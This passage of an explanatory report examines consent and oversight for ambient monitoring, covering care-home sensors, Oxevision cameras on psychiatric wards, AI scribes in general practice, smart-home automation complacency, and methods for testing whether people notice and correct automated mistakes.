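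The social workers avoided words such as "monitoring" and "watching" because these put tenants off. They compared the system to the sensors that open automatic doors. This helped people understand how it detected movement, but not that it let their daughter see when they got up. Tenants needed to know that to give informed consent, even if it made them more likely to refuse.

Chinese and Korean tenants gave up the system at the highest rate, largely because its false alarms disturbed their children. Social workers said the parents, not their children, objected to these calls. One Korean-speaking woman was out when a false alarm brought emergency services, who broke down her door. The building superintendent told her to pay for it, and she didn't know enough English to argue. The call centre also greeted everyone in English, so a social worker taught Chinese-speaking tenants to say "Chinese"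 in an emergency.

Other tenants kept the sensors but worked around them. Berridge (2015), in *Active subjects of passive monitoring*, calls some of this creative "misuse", and *Factors influencing technology use among low-income older adults*, a review of the research, gives examples. Some people changed their habits to avoid triggering alerts. Some who fell wanted to avoid going to hospital, so they moved around on the floor to stop the system from alerting their family. This override was dangerous because the sensors would also register the movement of a badly injured person. If people could have told the system "I've fallen, but don't call anyone yet", someone would at least have had the chance to ask whether they were hurt.

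Other people are glad to have sensors. One resident in *The Lived Experience of Older Adults with Monitoring Technologies* said the technology made her more inclined to stay where she lived, and another hardly thought about it. A care home that assumed everyone with dementia would object could deprive some residents of something they valued, so it helps to ask them while they can still answer.

### Choosing before dementia advances

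*Let's Talk Tech* is a web application that a person with mild Alzheimer's disease goes through with a partner or relative. It covers location tracking, sensors in the home, web cameras and talking companion robots. For each technology, the pair read about what it does and its main risks and benefits, then discuss how they feel about it (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2022, *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*). The person with dementia can accept it, refuse it, accept it on certain conditions or choose an alternative. The application produces a summary that they can return to and edit.

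*Pilot Study of a Self-Administered Advance Planning Tool for Technology Use* (Berridge, Turner and Liu, 2022) describes a pilot that enrolled 33 pairs, each made up of a person with Alzheimer's and a care partner. Of these, 29 pairs finished, and all but one of those were couples. Both groups felt they understood the technologies better afterwards, and the care partners felt better prepared to make decisions. The improvements were generally larger for the care partners. *Let's Talk Tech* (Berridge, 2024) adds that the care partners' understanding improved for all four kinds of technology, but that of the people with Alzheimer's improved for only two.

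Every pair who finished had a written record, which most families lack when a care home first suggests a sensor. The pilot can't show whether families will follow the record years later. A record can also become outdated. Someone who accepted a camera in 2022 may be frightened of it in 2026, and the current fear should count for more than the old permission. An earlier refusal is harder to set aside, because the person made it when they understood the choice best.

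### Cameras in psychiatric bedrooms

On a mental health ward, the difficulty is often that patients lack freedom rather than capacity. Many can't leave because doctors have detained them under the Mental Health Act, and some already fear being watched. The best-known camera system on English wards is Oxevision, which its maker renamed LIO in 2025. It uses an infrared camera to track movement and measure pulse and breathing. Half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run these wards, have used it, according to figures cited in Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*.

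In its *Open letter on the use of Oxevision in inpatient settings*, the campaign group Stop Oxevision accused hospitals of putting cameras in all patients' bedrooms and monitoring them around the clock without continuing informed consent. Some patients chose to sleep in a bathroom or corridor, according to *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*. That amounts to refusal, whatever their care plans record. Campaigners' accounts can't establish how common this was, and some trusts have stricter rules. RDaSH's *Vision based patient monitoring system (VBPMS) policy*, from a trust in the north of England, requires staff to get explicit consent before they activate the system and forbids using it routinely for all patients.

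One argument for the cameras is that patients on these wards have a higher risk of accidental injury and of deliberate harm to themselves and others (*Economic evaluation of a vision-based patient monitoring and management system*, 2022). Staff also have to check on patients at night, and a camera can measure their breathing without waking them. North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare Trust (2025) tried the system on a ward for older people and a six-bed psychiatric intensive care unit. After six months, staff reported better monitoring of physical health and better sleep for patients.

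However, NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* cites a national research review which found that the evidence did not support using surveillance technology on these wards to improve safety or quality of care, or to cut costs. This finding is compatible with the favourable reports from Staffordshire. A nurse can see that a patient has slept through a check, but finding out whether fewer patients come to harm requires a comparison with similar wards.

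In its February 2025 principles, NHS England tells staff to seek consent from every patient who has capacity, and never to apply the technology to a whole ward. If a patient lacks capacity, staff need consent from someone with legal authority or a decision in the patient's best interests. If the patient regains capacity, staff must ask them before continuing. The patient also gets a written plan that gives the reason for using the technology, the next review and how to withdraw consent.

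The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and care services in England, updated its own guidance that August. Its *Brief guide* tells inspectors to look for an individual care plan or risk assessment, clear signage and no covert use. For detained patients, the guide tells providers to follow the Mental Health Act's code of practice and consider patients' views, while for everyone else it mentions consent or a best-interests assessment. This leaves some doubt about what should happen when a detained patient who has capacity refuses but staff believe her life is at risk.

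CQC's *Vision based monitoring systems* also tells providers not to use these systems for surveillance. Newer versions with radar show staff a dot or a stick figure instead of a picture. They protect a patient's dignity better, but they still record where she is in her bedroom, so they need her consent too.

NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, called the NHS principles "vague and disappointing" because they don't oblige trusts to do anything. In a 2025 update to *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023), the charity Rethink Mental Illness says it wants trusts to stop using Oxevision until they can show that they follow the principles.

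The most important decision may come from the Lampard Inquiry, which is examining more than 2,000 deaths of people under the care of mental health services in Essex. Its chair has said she would make interim recommendations if she found a possible urgent risk to patients, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks*. Campaigners told the inquiry that staff had relied on Oxevision cameras instead of checking in person, and that some patients had died as a result. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* reports that lawyers for bereaved families asked the inquiry on 20 October 2026 to recommend suspending the cameras across England. The maker says the system has helped staff respond to safety incidents.

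Residential care services in Ireland will have to declare where they use cameras and why, and review all the technology they already have, under new rules and guidance from the country's mental health and data protection regulators, according to Michael (2026), in *Residential care services will have to declare where CCTV is being used and why*. The review matters because residents may never have had a choice about the cameras already in place.

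### Asking patients about a scribe

Many doctors who use ambient scribes don't routinely ask patients for consent, though it should be easiest to get in a consulting room, where most patients can decide for themselves and the doctor can take notes by hand if a patient objects. For *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), Blease, Kharko and colleagues surveyed 1,003 general practitioners in the UK in August 2025. Of these, 141 were using an ambient scribe, and 89 of those users (63%) routinely asked for consent. Of those who routinely asked, 79 said that no more than 10% of patients declined.

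The other 52 users evidently didn't ask routinely. One compared the scribe to a dictaphone, for which she had never sought consent. But a doctor dictating a letter records only her own voice, while a scribe also records the patient's, including anything said about relatives or neighbours. Another GP relied on notices around the practice and on the consulting room desks. These inform patients, but leave it to them to interrupt the doctor and object.

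Even where few patients refuse an AI scribe, some of those who accept it may be unhappy with it. Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, surveyed 2,202 patients at Stanford Health Care in California. Clinicians there had to tell patients before recording, and patients could decline. About 70% found the scribe helpful, and 74% wanted their clinician to use it again, but 19% did not, although the scribe had run during their visit.

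Some of those patients may have changed their minds during the appointment, and others may have agreed because refusing seemed awkward. The researchers didn't ask why. They surveyed only English-speaking adults whose visits had involved a scribe, which left out anyone who had declined. Nearly 60% of respondents were 70 or older, and there was no response rate. The results still suggest that clinicians should ask again at the next visit instead of treating one yes as permanent.

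Some clinics record consent in the medical note. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in Hawaii in which 79 clinicians used a scribe for three months, after asking patients for verbal consent and documenting it. The study didn't record refusals, so it doesn't show how often patients said no, or whether some clinicians never heard a refusal because they asked in a way that discouraged one.

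A statement in a patient's notes that they agreed to be recorded is weak evidence of consent if software can insert it. In November 2025, a patient of Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, filed a proposed class action over an ambient scribe. He alleged that the group had recorded his appointment without his consent and that his notes said he had agreed. These are allegations, not findings, but any clinic whose notes include such a statement by default has the same problem. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording, while other US states have different rules. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, warns that stored recordings, transcripts and drafts may also become evidence in court.

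### Errors that read well

Of the 141 GPs who used scribes, 32% saw errors often or always. Most considered the errors minor or moderate, but 20 rated them significant to critical. GPs thought errors were most likely when several people were in the room, when the patient had a complicated history, or when the patient's main language wasn't English. Blease and colleagues recruited doctors through an online network, and early users may be unusually keen on the technology, so other doctors may well have a worse experience.

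An AI scribe produces a note in stages, and each stage can introduce a different mistake. Software first transcribes the conversation, then identifies who said what, and finally uses a language model to turn the transcript into a note. If the software mixes up the speakers, it can record a doctor's question, "Any chest pain?", as the patient's complaint. The note can also attribute a mother's diabetes to the patient. At the last stage, the model may record a symptom the patient denied having, or present a tentative diagnosis as certain.

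Omissions are probably the hardest mistakes to catch. They made up about three-quarters of all errors in a simulated test of five scribes that Kuhn cites. A doctor may notice a wrong medicine more easily than a missing one, because the paragraph still reads well without it. Kuhn argues that fluent writing also discourages careful checking. This is plausible, but Kuhn's review doesn't measure which errors clinicians overlook.

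The Hawaiian pilot shows why clinicians' own ratings can't settle the question. Clinicians rated 494 of more than 25,600 notes, and judged 87% accurate and 83% thorough. They submitted 21% of the rated notes without edits. Some of those drafts may have needed no changes. But a doctor who has forgotten that a patient mentioned dizziness will not notice that the draft omits it, and will rate the note as thorough.

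To find the errors that clinicians miss, someone else would have to compare signed notes with the recordings. In Hawaii, the company deleted recordings after 30 days, which protects patients' privacy but leaves only that long for the comparison. Each week, a clinic could ask a few patients for permission to have a colleague check their notes this way.

Doctors can also spot omissions more easily if they write down the three or four most important points of the consultation before opening the draft, because reading the draft first is likely to shape what they remember. They should then check medicines, doses, allergies and denied symptoms, and make sure that each statement is attributed to the right person.

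### Procedures for the three settings

| | Care home | Mental health ward | Consulting room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | The resident, or a person with legal authority, or a best-interests decision | The patient if able, with the same alternatives as in a care home | The patient and anyone else present |
| Who can pause it | The resident and any care worker on duty | The patient by asking any nurse | Anyone in the room |
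| Who checks its output | Staff in person, and a manager who reviews alarms and viewing logs | Nurses in person, and a reviewer from outside the ward | The clinician before signing, and a colleague for a sample |
| What counts as refusal | Words, distress, or covering, removing or avoiding the device | Words, a covered lens, or sleeping elsewhere | "No", "I'd rather not", or obvious reluctance |

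In a care home, staff often have to judge whether a resident's distress has anything to do with the device. The woman who panicked without her fob shows that removing a device can cause distress too. A home could handle it as follows:

1. Before installing anything, ask relatives and regular carers how the resident shows contentment and distress, and write this down next to the reason for the device.
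2. Watch for those signs on the first few days and nights, and again after any change to the device or the resident's health.
3. If the resident covers, removes or avoids the device, or becomes distressed near it, treat this as a refusal. Pause the device during that shift and check on the resident in person.
4. Keep it off for several days. If the distress stops, leave it off. If it continues, look for another cause, but don't take this as permission to switch the device back on.
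5. If staff still think the resident needs it, make a new decision with a relative or an independent advocate. Consider a less intrusive option first, such as a lower bed or a mat instead of a camera, and set a date to review the decision.

On a ward, a nurse should ask for consent when the patient is calm enough to consider the question, not in the middle of admission. Until then, the camera should stay off and staff should check on the patient in person. If the patient refuses or withdraws consent, a nurse should cover the lens where the patient can see it, because someone who fears being watched has little reason to trust an indicator light. To override a detained patient's refusal, staff should need a senior clinician's written reason for that patient, which should never be low staffing. The override should expire within a day or so, and someone who doesn't work on the ward should review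 it.

In a consulting room, the clinician can ask before starting the scribe: "I'd like to use software that records us and drafts my notes. I can easily write them myself. Which would you prefer?" A companion or interpreter should get the same choice. If someone asks to stop the recording halfway through, the clinician should end it, offer to delete it and write the rest of the notes by hand. A patient who says nothing and glances at the microphone hasn't agreed, so the clinician should leave it off.

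## How people come to rely on the system, and what happens when it fails

Care homes and hospitals have staff on duty who should notice when a monitoring system goes wrong, but in an ordinary home nobody has that job. People watch a new system closely, adjust it until it suits them and then lose interest, so a failure months later can take them by surprise.

### From checking everything to a green dot

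Timo Jakobi and colleagues followed this change in 12 households over two years for *Evolving Needs in IoT Control and Accountability* (2018). The households installed do-it-yourself systems of thermostats, smart plugs and sensors, and wrote rules to automate them. They began with about ten devices each, and some ended up with more than 30. Jakobi's dissertation, *Incorporating Usable Privacy into Connected Devices* (2019), gives the fullest account of the study.

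At first, people wanted every detail because they didn't trust the devices or their own settings. One family sometimes switched on the hall light while on holiday and used a camera to check that it had come on. Another household had the system send an email whenever a door opened, just to test the sensor. The manufacturer's log helped little because it covered only the last two or three days and motion sensors filled it with entries. One household never worked out why its lights were sometimes still on in the morning.

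After about 13 months, the researchers gave the households a new interface with a timeline of the day's events. The households opened it 1,394 times in three months. Most visits (60%) lasted less than ten seconds, but 28% lasted more than three minutes, which suggests that people either glanced at it or had something to investigate. The average visit was longest in the first two weeks.

According to Jakobi, people's early need for detail began to fade after a couple of weeks to three months, depending on the household's technical experience. It returned for some weeks whenever someone changed the software or added a device. Once everything was running steadily, people wanted information only when something was wrong. "A green dot would be enough for me," one participant said, as long as it turned red if anything odd happened. Some households no longer looked at the interface and just noticed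 whether the home was working as they wanted.

The researchers call this management by exception. It depends on the system detecting exceptions, and participants expected it to learn their routines and report anything unusual. The researchers couldn't extract those routines from the logs, so they never built or tested such an alert. A simpler dot could show flat batteries and lost connections, but it would stay green if someone had set up a rule incorrectly and the rule ran as written.

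### Relying on the person who set it up

The 12-household study did not examine how needs differed within a family. The REFIT project in Loughborough, England, which equipped 20 homes with remotely controlled radiators and plugs, provides some evidence on this. *Smart homes, control and energy management*, by Hargreaves, Hauxwell-Baldwin and colleagues, is a close study of four of those homes during the first few months.

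In one home, a semi-retired engineer called John (all names are pseudonyms) set up the heating schedules. His wife, Jane, still got the warm towels she liked, but she had to ask him for any changes. "If anything happened to John I would be in deep trouble," she said. When John went out during a visit from his pregnant daughter and her five-year-old, he came home to a note asking him to put the heating on because they were freezing. The radiators had valves that people could turn by hand, but the visitors either didn't realise this or didn't want to interfere.

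In the second home, Louise had always run the heating, and her husband, Henry, hadn't known how to use it. Henry helped configure the new system and grouped the two living-room radiators together. When Louise turned one down, it no longer responded as she expected. They argued, and she felt she had lost control. Henry gained little, because he found the software frustrating. They later separated the radiators and seemed keen to go back to adjusting them by hand.

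The other two homes had fewer conflicts, because the women who already ran the household also took charge of the technology. Lucy used it to set detailed schedules for each room, while her husband said he would find it very difficult to change anything. Ingrid, who called herself something of a technophobe, was surprised that she checked the temperatures on her phone every day. She paid particular attention to her children's rooms, which kept getting warmer than she had planned. Her husband was happy to leave the system to her.

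In three of the four homes, the system gave one person more control and left others depending on that person as well as on the equipment. Hargreaves and colleagues present these results as preliminary, and four homes are too few to establish how common the pattern is. Still, it isn't enough to ask only the owner whether the household could cope with a failure, because Jane and the visiting daughter would have given a different answer from John's.

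### The house that had to teach

An older experiment suggests what people like Jane need to learn. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Michael Mozer fitted his own home near Boulder, Colorado, with software that controlled the lights, heating and hot water. In *Lessons From An Adaptive House*, Mozer, Dodier and colleagues describe the home as a house that programs itself. The lighting software was designed to keep down the combined cost of electricity and a one-cent penalty for each light that someone adjusted by hand.

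Under that scheme, the software records no discomfort on an evening when nobody touches a switch. This is reasonable if the occupants are content, but it would record the same for someone who had given up, or who didn't think they were allowed to change anything.

Mozer and colleagues' lessons from the project included hiding the interface and giving occupants the information they need to make good decisions, such as what will happen if they turn up the thermostat. These are compatible because people can do without a control panel and still need to understand the consequences of what they do. Another lesson was "mutual adaptation", so occupants also have to learn something from a home that learns from them. The evidence for this is the builders' experience with one house, whose owner understood it far better than most people would.

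### Why a more reliable system can leave people less prepared

Automation complacency means checking a system less than its error rate warrants, because it usually works. Checking less is sensible to a degree, since inspecting a reliable thermostat every day would waste time, but it is hard to know how much less to check.

Suppose that a fault stays hidden until someone looks. If faults begin at random times, each will last for half the interval between checks on average. Let *f* be the number of faults per day, *h* the harm that a fault does each day, *k* the bother of one check and *T* the number of days between checks. The average daily cost is then:

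*k*/*T* + *fhT*/2

As checks become rarer, the first part falls and the second rises. The total is lowest when *T* = √(2*k*/*fh*). If faults become 12 times rarer, the best interval is only about 3.5 times longer (√12). A household that was right to check a fault-prone thermostat every week should check a more reliable one about every 24 days.

| Thermostat | Faults a year | Time between checks | Days a year with a fault |
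|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable, checked often | 12 | 7 days | 42 |
| Reliable, checked sensibly | 1 | 24 days | 12 |
| Reliable, mostly ignored | 1 | 6 months | 91 |

These invented numbers show how a better device can spend more time in a faulty state than a worse one. The better device isn't the cause, because with sensible checking the household does less work and has fewer bad days than it would with the worse one.

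People find it hard to keep checking at the sensible interval because they find nothing wrong on most checks. If a thermostat has one fault a year, someone who checks it every 24 days will usually find nothing wrong about 15 times before finding a problem, and giving up seems reasonable after the first ten.

People who rely on automation also lose practice. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial process control, that automation takes away the routine work that kept people skilled but leaves them to handle the unusual situations. An operator who has to take over from a system that rarely fails may not have run the plant by hand for months.

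### From the cockpit to the living room

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested complacency in 1993 with a simulated flight task. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines, and they had to catch any engine problems it missed. They caught about a third of these problems when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to catch these problems missed very few.

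The last result matters most for homes, where people nearly always have something else to do. It suggests that the volunteers missed problems because they were attending to other tasks, not because they couldn't recognise them. A parent cooking dinner has even less reason to watch a thermostat than a volunteer had to watch an engine gauge.

The percentages themselves don't apply to ambient systems. The volunteers knew monitoring was part of their task. They also faced many failures in a short time, while a household may go a year without one. Pilots have training, checklists and a colleague in the next seat. A clinician who has to sign a scribe's draft is in a situation more like a pilot's than anyone at home is.

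Homes have some advantages, because many faults do little harm and people can feel when a room is too cold. But people can feel a fault only if it causes discomfort while they are there. It is also unfair to call a babysitter complacent for failing to check a system that nobody asked her to watch. In a home, the remedy has to work even if nobody has agreed to monitor the system.

### Cooling an empty house

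Yang, Newman and Forlizzi returned to nine of the Nest households 12 to 21 months after installation and found several unnoticed failures (*Making Sustainability Sustainable*). By then, most people used the thermostat only to change the temperature. One man said he had "faith in it" but hadn't checked that it was doing its job. When the researchers asked why, he said it was computerised and fancy, and lit up when he put his hand near it.

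Before the interviews, the researchers asked participants to send in their current schedules and energy histories. Five people were surprised by what these showed:

- One man switched his thermostat to "away" for a weekend, not realising that this mode was set to 80°F (27°C). His normal daytime setting for an empty house was 85°F (29°C), so the air conditioning worked harder than if he had left it on that setting.
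- Another had checked his phone after leaving on a Friday and seen that the thermostat was in away mode. It later started cooling the house while he and his wife were still away.
- A woman said that her thermostat sensed when people were home and adjusted itself. Her husband then found that one of their two thermostats had no schedule at all, although its learning feature was on.

Yang and colleagues conclude that these people would not have noticed the problems without the follow-up interviews. They could still change the settings but no longer knew what the settings were, and because the house was empty, they felt no discomfort that would have prompted them to check.

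This problem also occurs with ordinary programmable thermostats. The same paper describes people who set a schedule on theirs once a season and left it alone. But they at least knew that any savings depended on the schedule they had chosen, while the Nest owners thought the device was taking care of the savings.

### Awake in a bed that won't respond

On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud computing service disrupted websites and connected devices in many countries for much of the day. The outage affected beds from Eight Sleep, an American company whose mattress covers heat or cool the sleeper and adjust the temperature during the night. The beds' controls depended on distant servers. Some customers reported that their beds were too hot, and others said theirs were stuck in a raised position.

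These customers had the opposite problem from the Nest owners. They noticed the failure at once and knew what they wanted, but the usual control didn't work, so they couldn't change the temperature of their bed or, in some cases, lie flat. Unplugging a bed would stop the heating but wouldn't lower a motorised base.

Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised, and the company soon added a backup mode that lets a phone control the bed over Bluetooth, without the internet. The equipment in the bedroom could evidently work without the servers, but the company hadn't given customers a way to use it offline.

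### When reliance is warranted

People can reasonably rely on a system without watching it, depending on how often it fails, how quickly they would notice a failure, how much harm it could do before then, and whether someone present can manage without the system. If a reading lamp doesn't come on, its owner can see that and use another lamp. A fall detector with a flat battery looks exactly like one that has detected no falls, so it needs regular testing even if it has never failed.

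| | Signs of warranted reliance | Signs of unwarranted reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for trust | Someone has compared the record with what actually happened | The device looks advanced, or nobody has complained |
| Knowledge | People can say what it is set to do and what it can't detect | People describe abilities it doesn't have |
| After a change | Someone checks more closely for a while | Everyone assumes the old settings still apply |
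| Without it | Anyone at home can manage the basics | Only one person can, or nobody |

The 12 households were sensible to watch more closely after each change. They would have been wrong to relax completely afterwards, because a rule can stop suiting a family even if nobody changes it, for example when someone starts working from home.

Good average performance doesn't show what will happen when a system fails, either. Mozer and colleagues simulated their predictive heating using eight months of real occupancy records from the house. Counting both energy and discomfort, it cost $6.77 a day, compared with $7.49 for heating that responded only when people were home and $7.85 for a constant temperature. This is a good reason to use the predictions, but the simulation assumed a perfect model of how the house warmed up and doesn't show what would happen if a sensor failed.

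### What helps, and how good the evidence is

| Countermeasure | What it helps with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that work offline | A lost connection or a failed server | Outages show the need, but no trial shows that households can use them under pressure |
| Periodic review | Wrong or outdated settings that cause no discomfort | Interviews exposed problems in four of nine Nest households, without a comparison group |
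| Occasional manual operation | Lost skills and declining attention | Laboratory support from a flight task, but none from homes |
| Alerts when the system is unsure | Doubtful readings and unusual events | Households asked for them, but nobody in these studies tested one |

Offline controls are most urgently needed on anything that heats, locks, lifts or raises an alarm. People already turn to physical controls when the internet fails, but those controls also have to be obvious to someone who has never used them. John's daughter was cold even though the house had radiator valves throughout. A label such as "Turn for heat, works without the app" might have been enough to help her.

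Periodic reviews have the best evidence from real homes, although the Nest interviews were not designed to test them. People who find a problem may still not fix it. One woman said she might start checking her thermostat before leaving for the day, then admitted that she wouldn't. Households should therefore correct any wrong settings during the review. A review could take ten minutes at the start of each heating and cooling season, and after any new device, update or change in the family's routine. The household would compare the past week's log with where people actually were, then check what the system is set to do when the house is empty.

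Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy reported in 1996 that volunteers who took over the engine task for ten minutes were better at catching the automatic system's failures afterwards. Nobody has shown that running the heating by hand for an evening does the same for a family, but it would at least reveal who can't do it, provided the person who normally runs the system stays out of the way. In John and Jane's house, Jane should be the one to try. People who depend on a system for their safety shouldn't have to go without it for practice, so a test with a carer present would be better for them.

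Alerts are the most convenient countermeasure and the least tested. They can help when a sensor gives contradictory readings, but not when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision. For example, a thermostat that cools an empty house to its set temperature detects no uncertainty that would trigger an alert. An alert sent through the cloud will also fail to arrive during an outage, when people need it. The green dot should therefore be a light in the home that turns red whenever it stops receiving a regular signal from the system, so that people don't mistake a lost connection for normal operation.

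## Testing whether the oversight works

A green status light can show that a system is running, but not that anyone would notice and correct a bad decision. The override log is the easiest evidence to collect, but it looks the same whether people liked a change, missed it or believed that the controls were broken. If people reverse only 2% of a system's actions, its owner can't conclude from the log alone that they are happy with the other 98%.

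### Settings that people leave alone

*Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees* (Brown, Johnstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the temperatures office workers chose depended partly on the thermostat's default, which wouldn't happen if people always chose the temperature they wanted. During one winter, the researchers changed the default setpoints in an office building of the OECD, an international economic organisation, and recorded the settings that employees chose over six weeks. Lowering the default by 1°C reduced the chosen setting by 0.38°C on average. The researchers attributed 65% of this, about 0.25°C, to the employees' behaviour. The thermostats also had a maximum setting, which may account for some of the rest.

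Lowering the default thermostat setting by 1°C reduced the settings employees chose more than lowering it by 2°C did, according to the working-paper version. Employees evidently corrected the larger change but left much of the smaller one in place. A lack of overrides is therefore especially weak evidence of approval when the changes are small, as they are in Nest's Seasonal Savings. Employees who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment were less influenced by the default.

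Nelson-Poteet (2025), in *Nudgeable, to a Degree*, also asked people about the settings they had left alone. For four weeks in autumn 2024, University of Delaware staff remotely reset thermostats in five residence halls with 566 bedrooms, without telling the students. Students could move the heating setpoint up to 3°F (1.7°C) above or below 72°F (22°C). Staff lowered it by the full 3°F, either all at once or in weekly steps of 1°F, depending on the room. They repeated the resets at about 6 a.m., either twice a week or every weekday. They reset a fifth group of rooms only once, to 72°F at the start.

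Students in the rooms with repeated resets changed the temperature an average of 3.4 times in four weeks. More than three-quarters of those rooms stayed at the lowest setting throughout the second week after the resets stopped. This was probably partly because students agreed with the setting, since students in the comparison rooms also turned their thermostats down, by an average of 1.7°F (0.9°C). But thermostats in the reset rooms ended up more than 1°F (0.6°C) lower than those in the comparison rooms.

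In a survey afterwards, 24% of students said they hadn't known how to change the temperature in their own room. Another 27% figure came from students who thought their thermostat wasn't working properly, although the university checked every room and found none broken. A student in an earlier pilot tried the thermostat once and reported that "it didn't work, so I never did so again." Only 28% of those surveyed knew how to adjust the thermostats in the lounges and study rooms, which worked the same way as those in their bedrooms.

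Only a fifth of the students completed the survey, so these percentages may not hold for the rest. They do show that a log with few objections can include people who wanted to object but didn't. The log can also miss people who object in other ways, since a complaint to the facilities office doesn't appear in a thermostat's record. During a pilot in warm weather, students sent the university so many complaints that the researchers abandoned it after a week. Few objections in October are therefore weak evidence of how people will react in June.

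### From 1,000 mistakes to 168 corrections

An override rate can reveal very little. Suppose a system takes 10,000 unprompted actions, 1,000 of them wrong, and people never override the right ones.

| Step | Share that gets through | Wrong actions remaining in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the effect | 60% | 600 |
| They trace it to the system | 70% | 420 |
| They override it | 50% | 210 |
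| The correction lasts | 80% | 168 |

People override 210 actions, so the override rate is 2.1%. The other 832 wrong actions either stand or come back. If a much better system made only 210 mistakes and people overrode every one, its override rate would also be 2.1%. To tell the two systems apart, someone has to find out how many actions were wrong, including those nobody tried to correct.

A rising override rate can be a good sign. If a clearer display raised the noticing rate from 60% to 70%, overrides would increase from 210 to 245, even though the system made no more mistakes.

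The example also shows where improvement would pay off most.

| Step improved | Lasting corrections after a gain of 10 percentage points | Lasting corrections if the step were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 196 | 280 |
| Tracing | 192 | 240 |
| Overriding | 202 | 336 |
| Lasting | 189 | 210 |

Improving the weakest step, overriding, gives the largest gain. But even if people overrode every action they had traced to the system, two-thirds of the mistakes would remain uncorrected because of losses at the other steps. Raising all four steps by ten percentage points would give 302 lasting corrections, nearly as many as perfecting overriding. It might also be easier, since going from 50% to 100% usually means satisfying the people who are hardest to reach.

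These gains depend on the other steps staying the same when one improves, and often they don't. Suppose that half of the 1,000 mistakes are obvious, such as lights going out, and that people notice all of them. The other half are slight changes in temperature, of which people notice 20%, so they still notice 60% of mistakes overall. People trace 70% of both kinds to the system, but override 58% of the obvious mistakes they have traced and only 10% of the slight ones, which again makes 210 overrides. If a new display doubles the noticing of slight changes to 40%, overall noticing rises to 70%, but lasting corrections rise only from 168 to 174, rather than to the 196 given by the simple calculation, because people don't think most of the newly noticed changes are worth correcting.

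Steps can also affect each other. A notice that describes the change and how to undo it makes the change easier to notice, trace and override. When the last step fails and corrections keep disappearing, people may stop making them. Testers should therefore follow the same mistakes through all four steps instead of measuring each step on different people and multiplying the results.

### Staging harmless mistakes

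Real mistakes are hard to study because nobody knows when they happen. A tester can instead make the system do something wrong on purpose, at a known time, and watch what people do. The Delaware experiment came close to this, although its resets were meant to save energy, not to act as errors.

1. **List every unprompted action.** For each, write down the trigger, the effect, who feels it and which control reverses it. Oklahoma State University tells students in some of its housing that the thermostat moves to 78°F (26°C) when the last person leaves, and to 80°F (27°C) after 16 hours without anyone there. It also warns that propping the front door open sets off the first of these changes. That is a good candidate for a test, since a student who props the door open for a friend is plainly still at home.

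2. **Choose mistakes that can do no harm, and get ethical approval first.** Dimming a lamp by 30% or moving a setpoint by 1°C is usually safe. Locks, medical equipment and real alarms are not suitable. To test a fall detector, a member of staff can lie down on the floor while a colleague stands by. An organisation without an ethics board can ask an outside reviewer and a representative of the occupants. They should agree in advance on who can stop the test and when.

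3. **Ask people to take part without giving them the dates.** They can agree to a few months in which the system will sometimes make deliberate mistakes. This will make them more watchful, so the mistakes should start several weeks later. The Delaware students got no warning, with the approval of the university's ethics board. Afterwards, 60 of the 235 who responded said the study had affected them negatively, and 72 would not have accepted $25 to take part for another term. Even small changes in temperature are therefore not harmless to everyone.

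4. **Include periods or rooms without a staged mistake.** People sometimes report changes that never happened. Among Delaware students whose rooms had repeated resets, 84 of 167 (50%) thought their room had been part of the study. So did 22 of 62 (35%) in the comparison rooms. If students who had noticed nothing guessed "yes" equally often in both groups, only about 23% had really noticed something, because 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.35 is about 0.50.

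5. **Measure each step separately.** Start with an open question, such as "Has anything in the room changed this afternoon?", and offer a list of possible changes only afterwards. In the webcam experiment, many more people picked the light from a list than mentioned it unprompted. Then ask what people think caused the change. The log can supply the time until they overrode it, and a check the next day and a week later will show whether the correction lasted.

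6. **Report the results separately for each group.** If 90% of owners and 10% of bystanders notice a mistake, the average of 50% describes neither. People with impairments need their own results too. Someone who is blind won't see an indicator light, and someone who uses a wheelchair may know exactly what is wrong but be unable to reach the wall control. If someone with dementia can't answer questions, testers should watch for distress and leave out anyone who seems unwilling.

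7. **Ask a random sample of the people who did nothing why they did nothing.** Their answers determine what needs fixing.

8. **Repeat the test after several months.** By then people will be paying less attention, and some of the occupants may have changed.

Results for the time to override must also include people who never override the mistake. Suppose that 10 out of 40 people reverse a change by the end of the day, typically after 20 minutes. The report should state that a quarter of people had reversed the change by the end of the day. Giving the time to override as 20 minutes would make the control sound quick and easy, even though most people didn't use it.

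The reasons for inaction call for quite different remedies.

| Reason for doing nothing | What to do about it |
|---|---|
| "I didn't notice" | Make the signal clearer, or check that it reaches the right people |
| "I thought it was the weather" | Name the system in the notice |
| "I thought it was broken" | Have the control confirm each change at once, even if the room responds slowly |
| "It isn't my place to change it" | State next to the control who may use it |
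| "I'd get into trouble" | Provide a way to object that doesn't go through the employer or account holder |
| "I preferred it that way" | Nothing, but ask again when the season changes |

Only the last answer indicates approval. A Delaware student gave a version of the fourth answer when asked about the communal rooms: "It's not my space alone so I should not have control over it." Better displays would not help that student. In the survey, two-thirds of students said other people's comfort affected how they set the temperature in their own rooms, most of which had two occupants. Considerate people may put up with a bad decision because they assume everyone else likes it.

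### How many observations a test needs

Suppose that a tester expects about 20% of people to notice a certain mistake and wants to measure this to within five percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence. The number of observations is:

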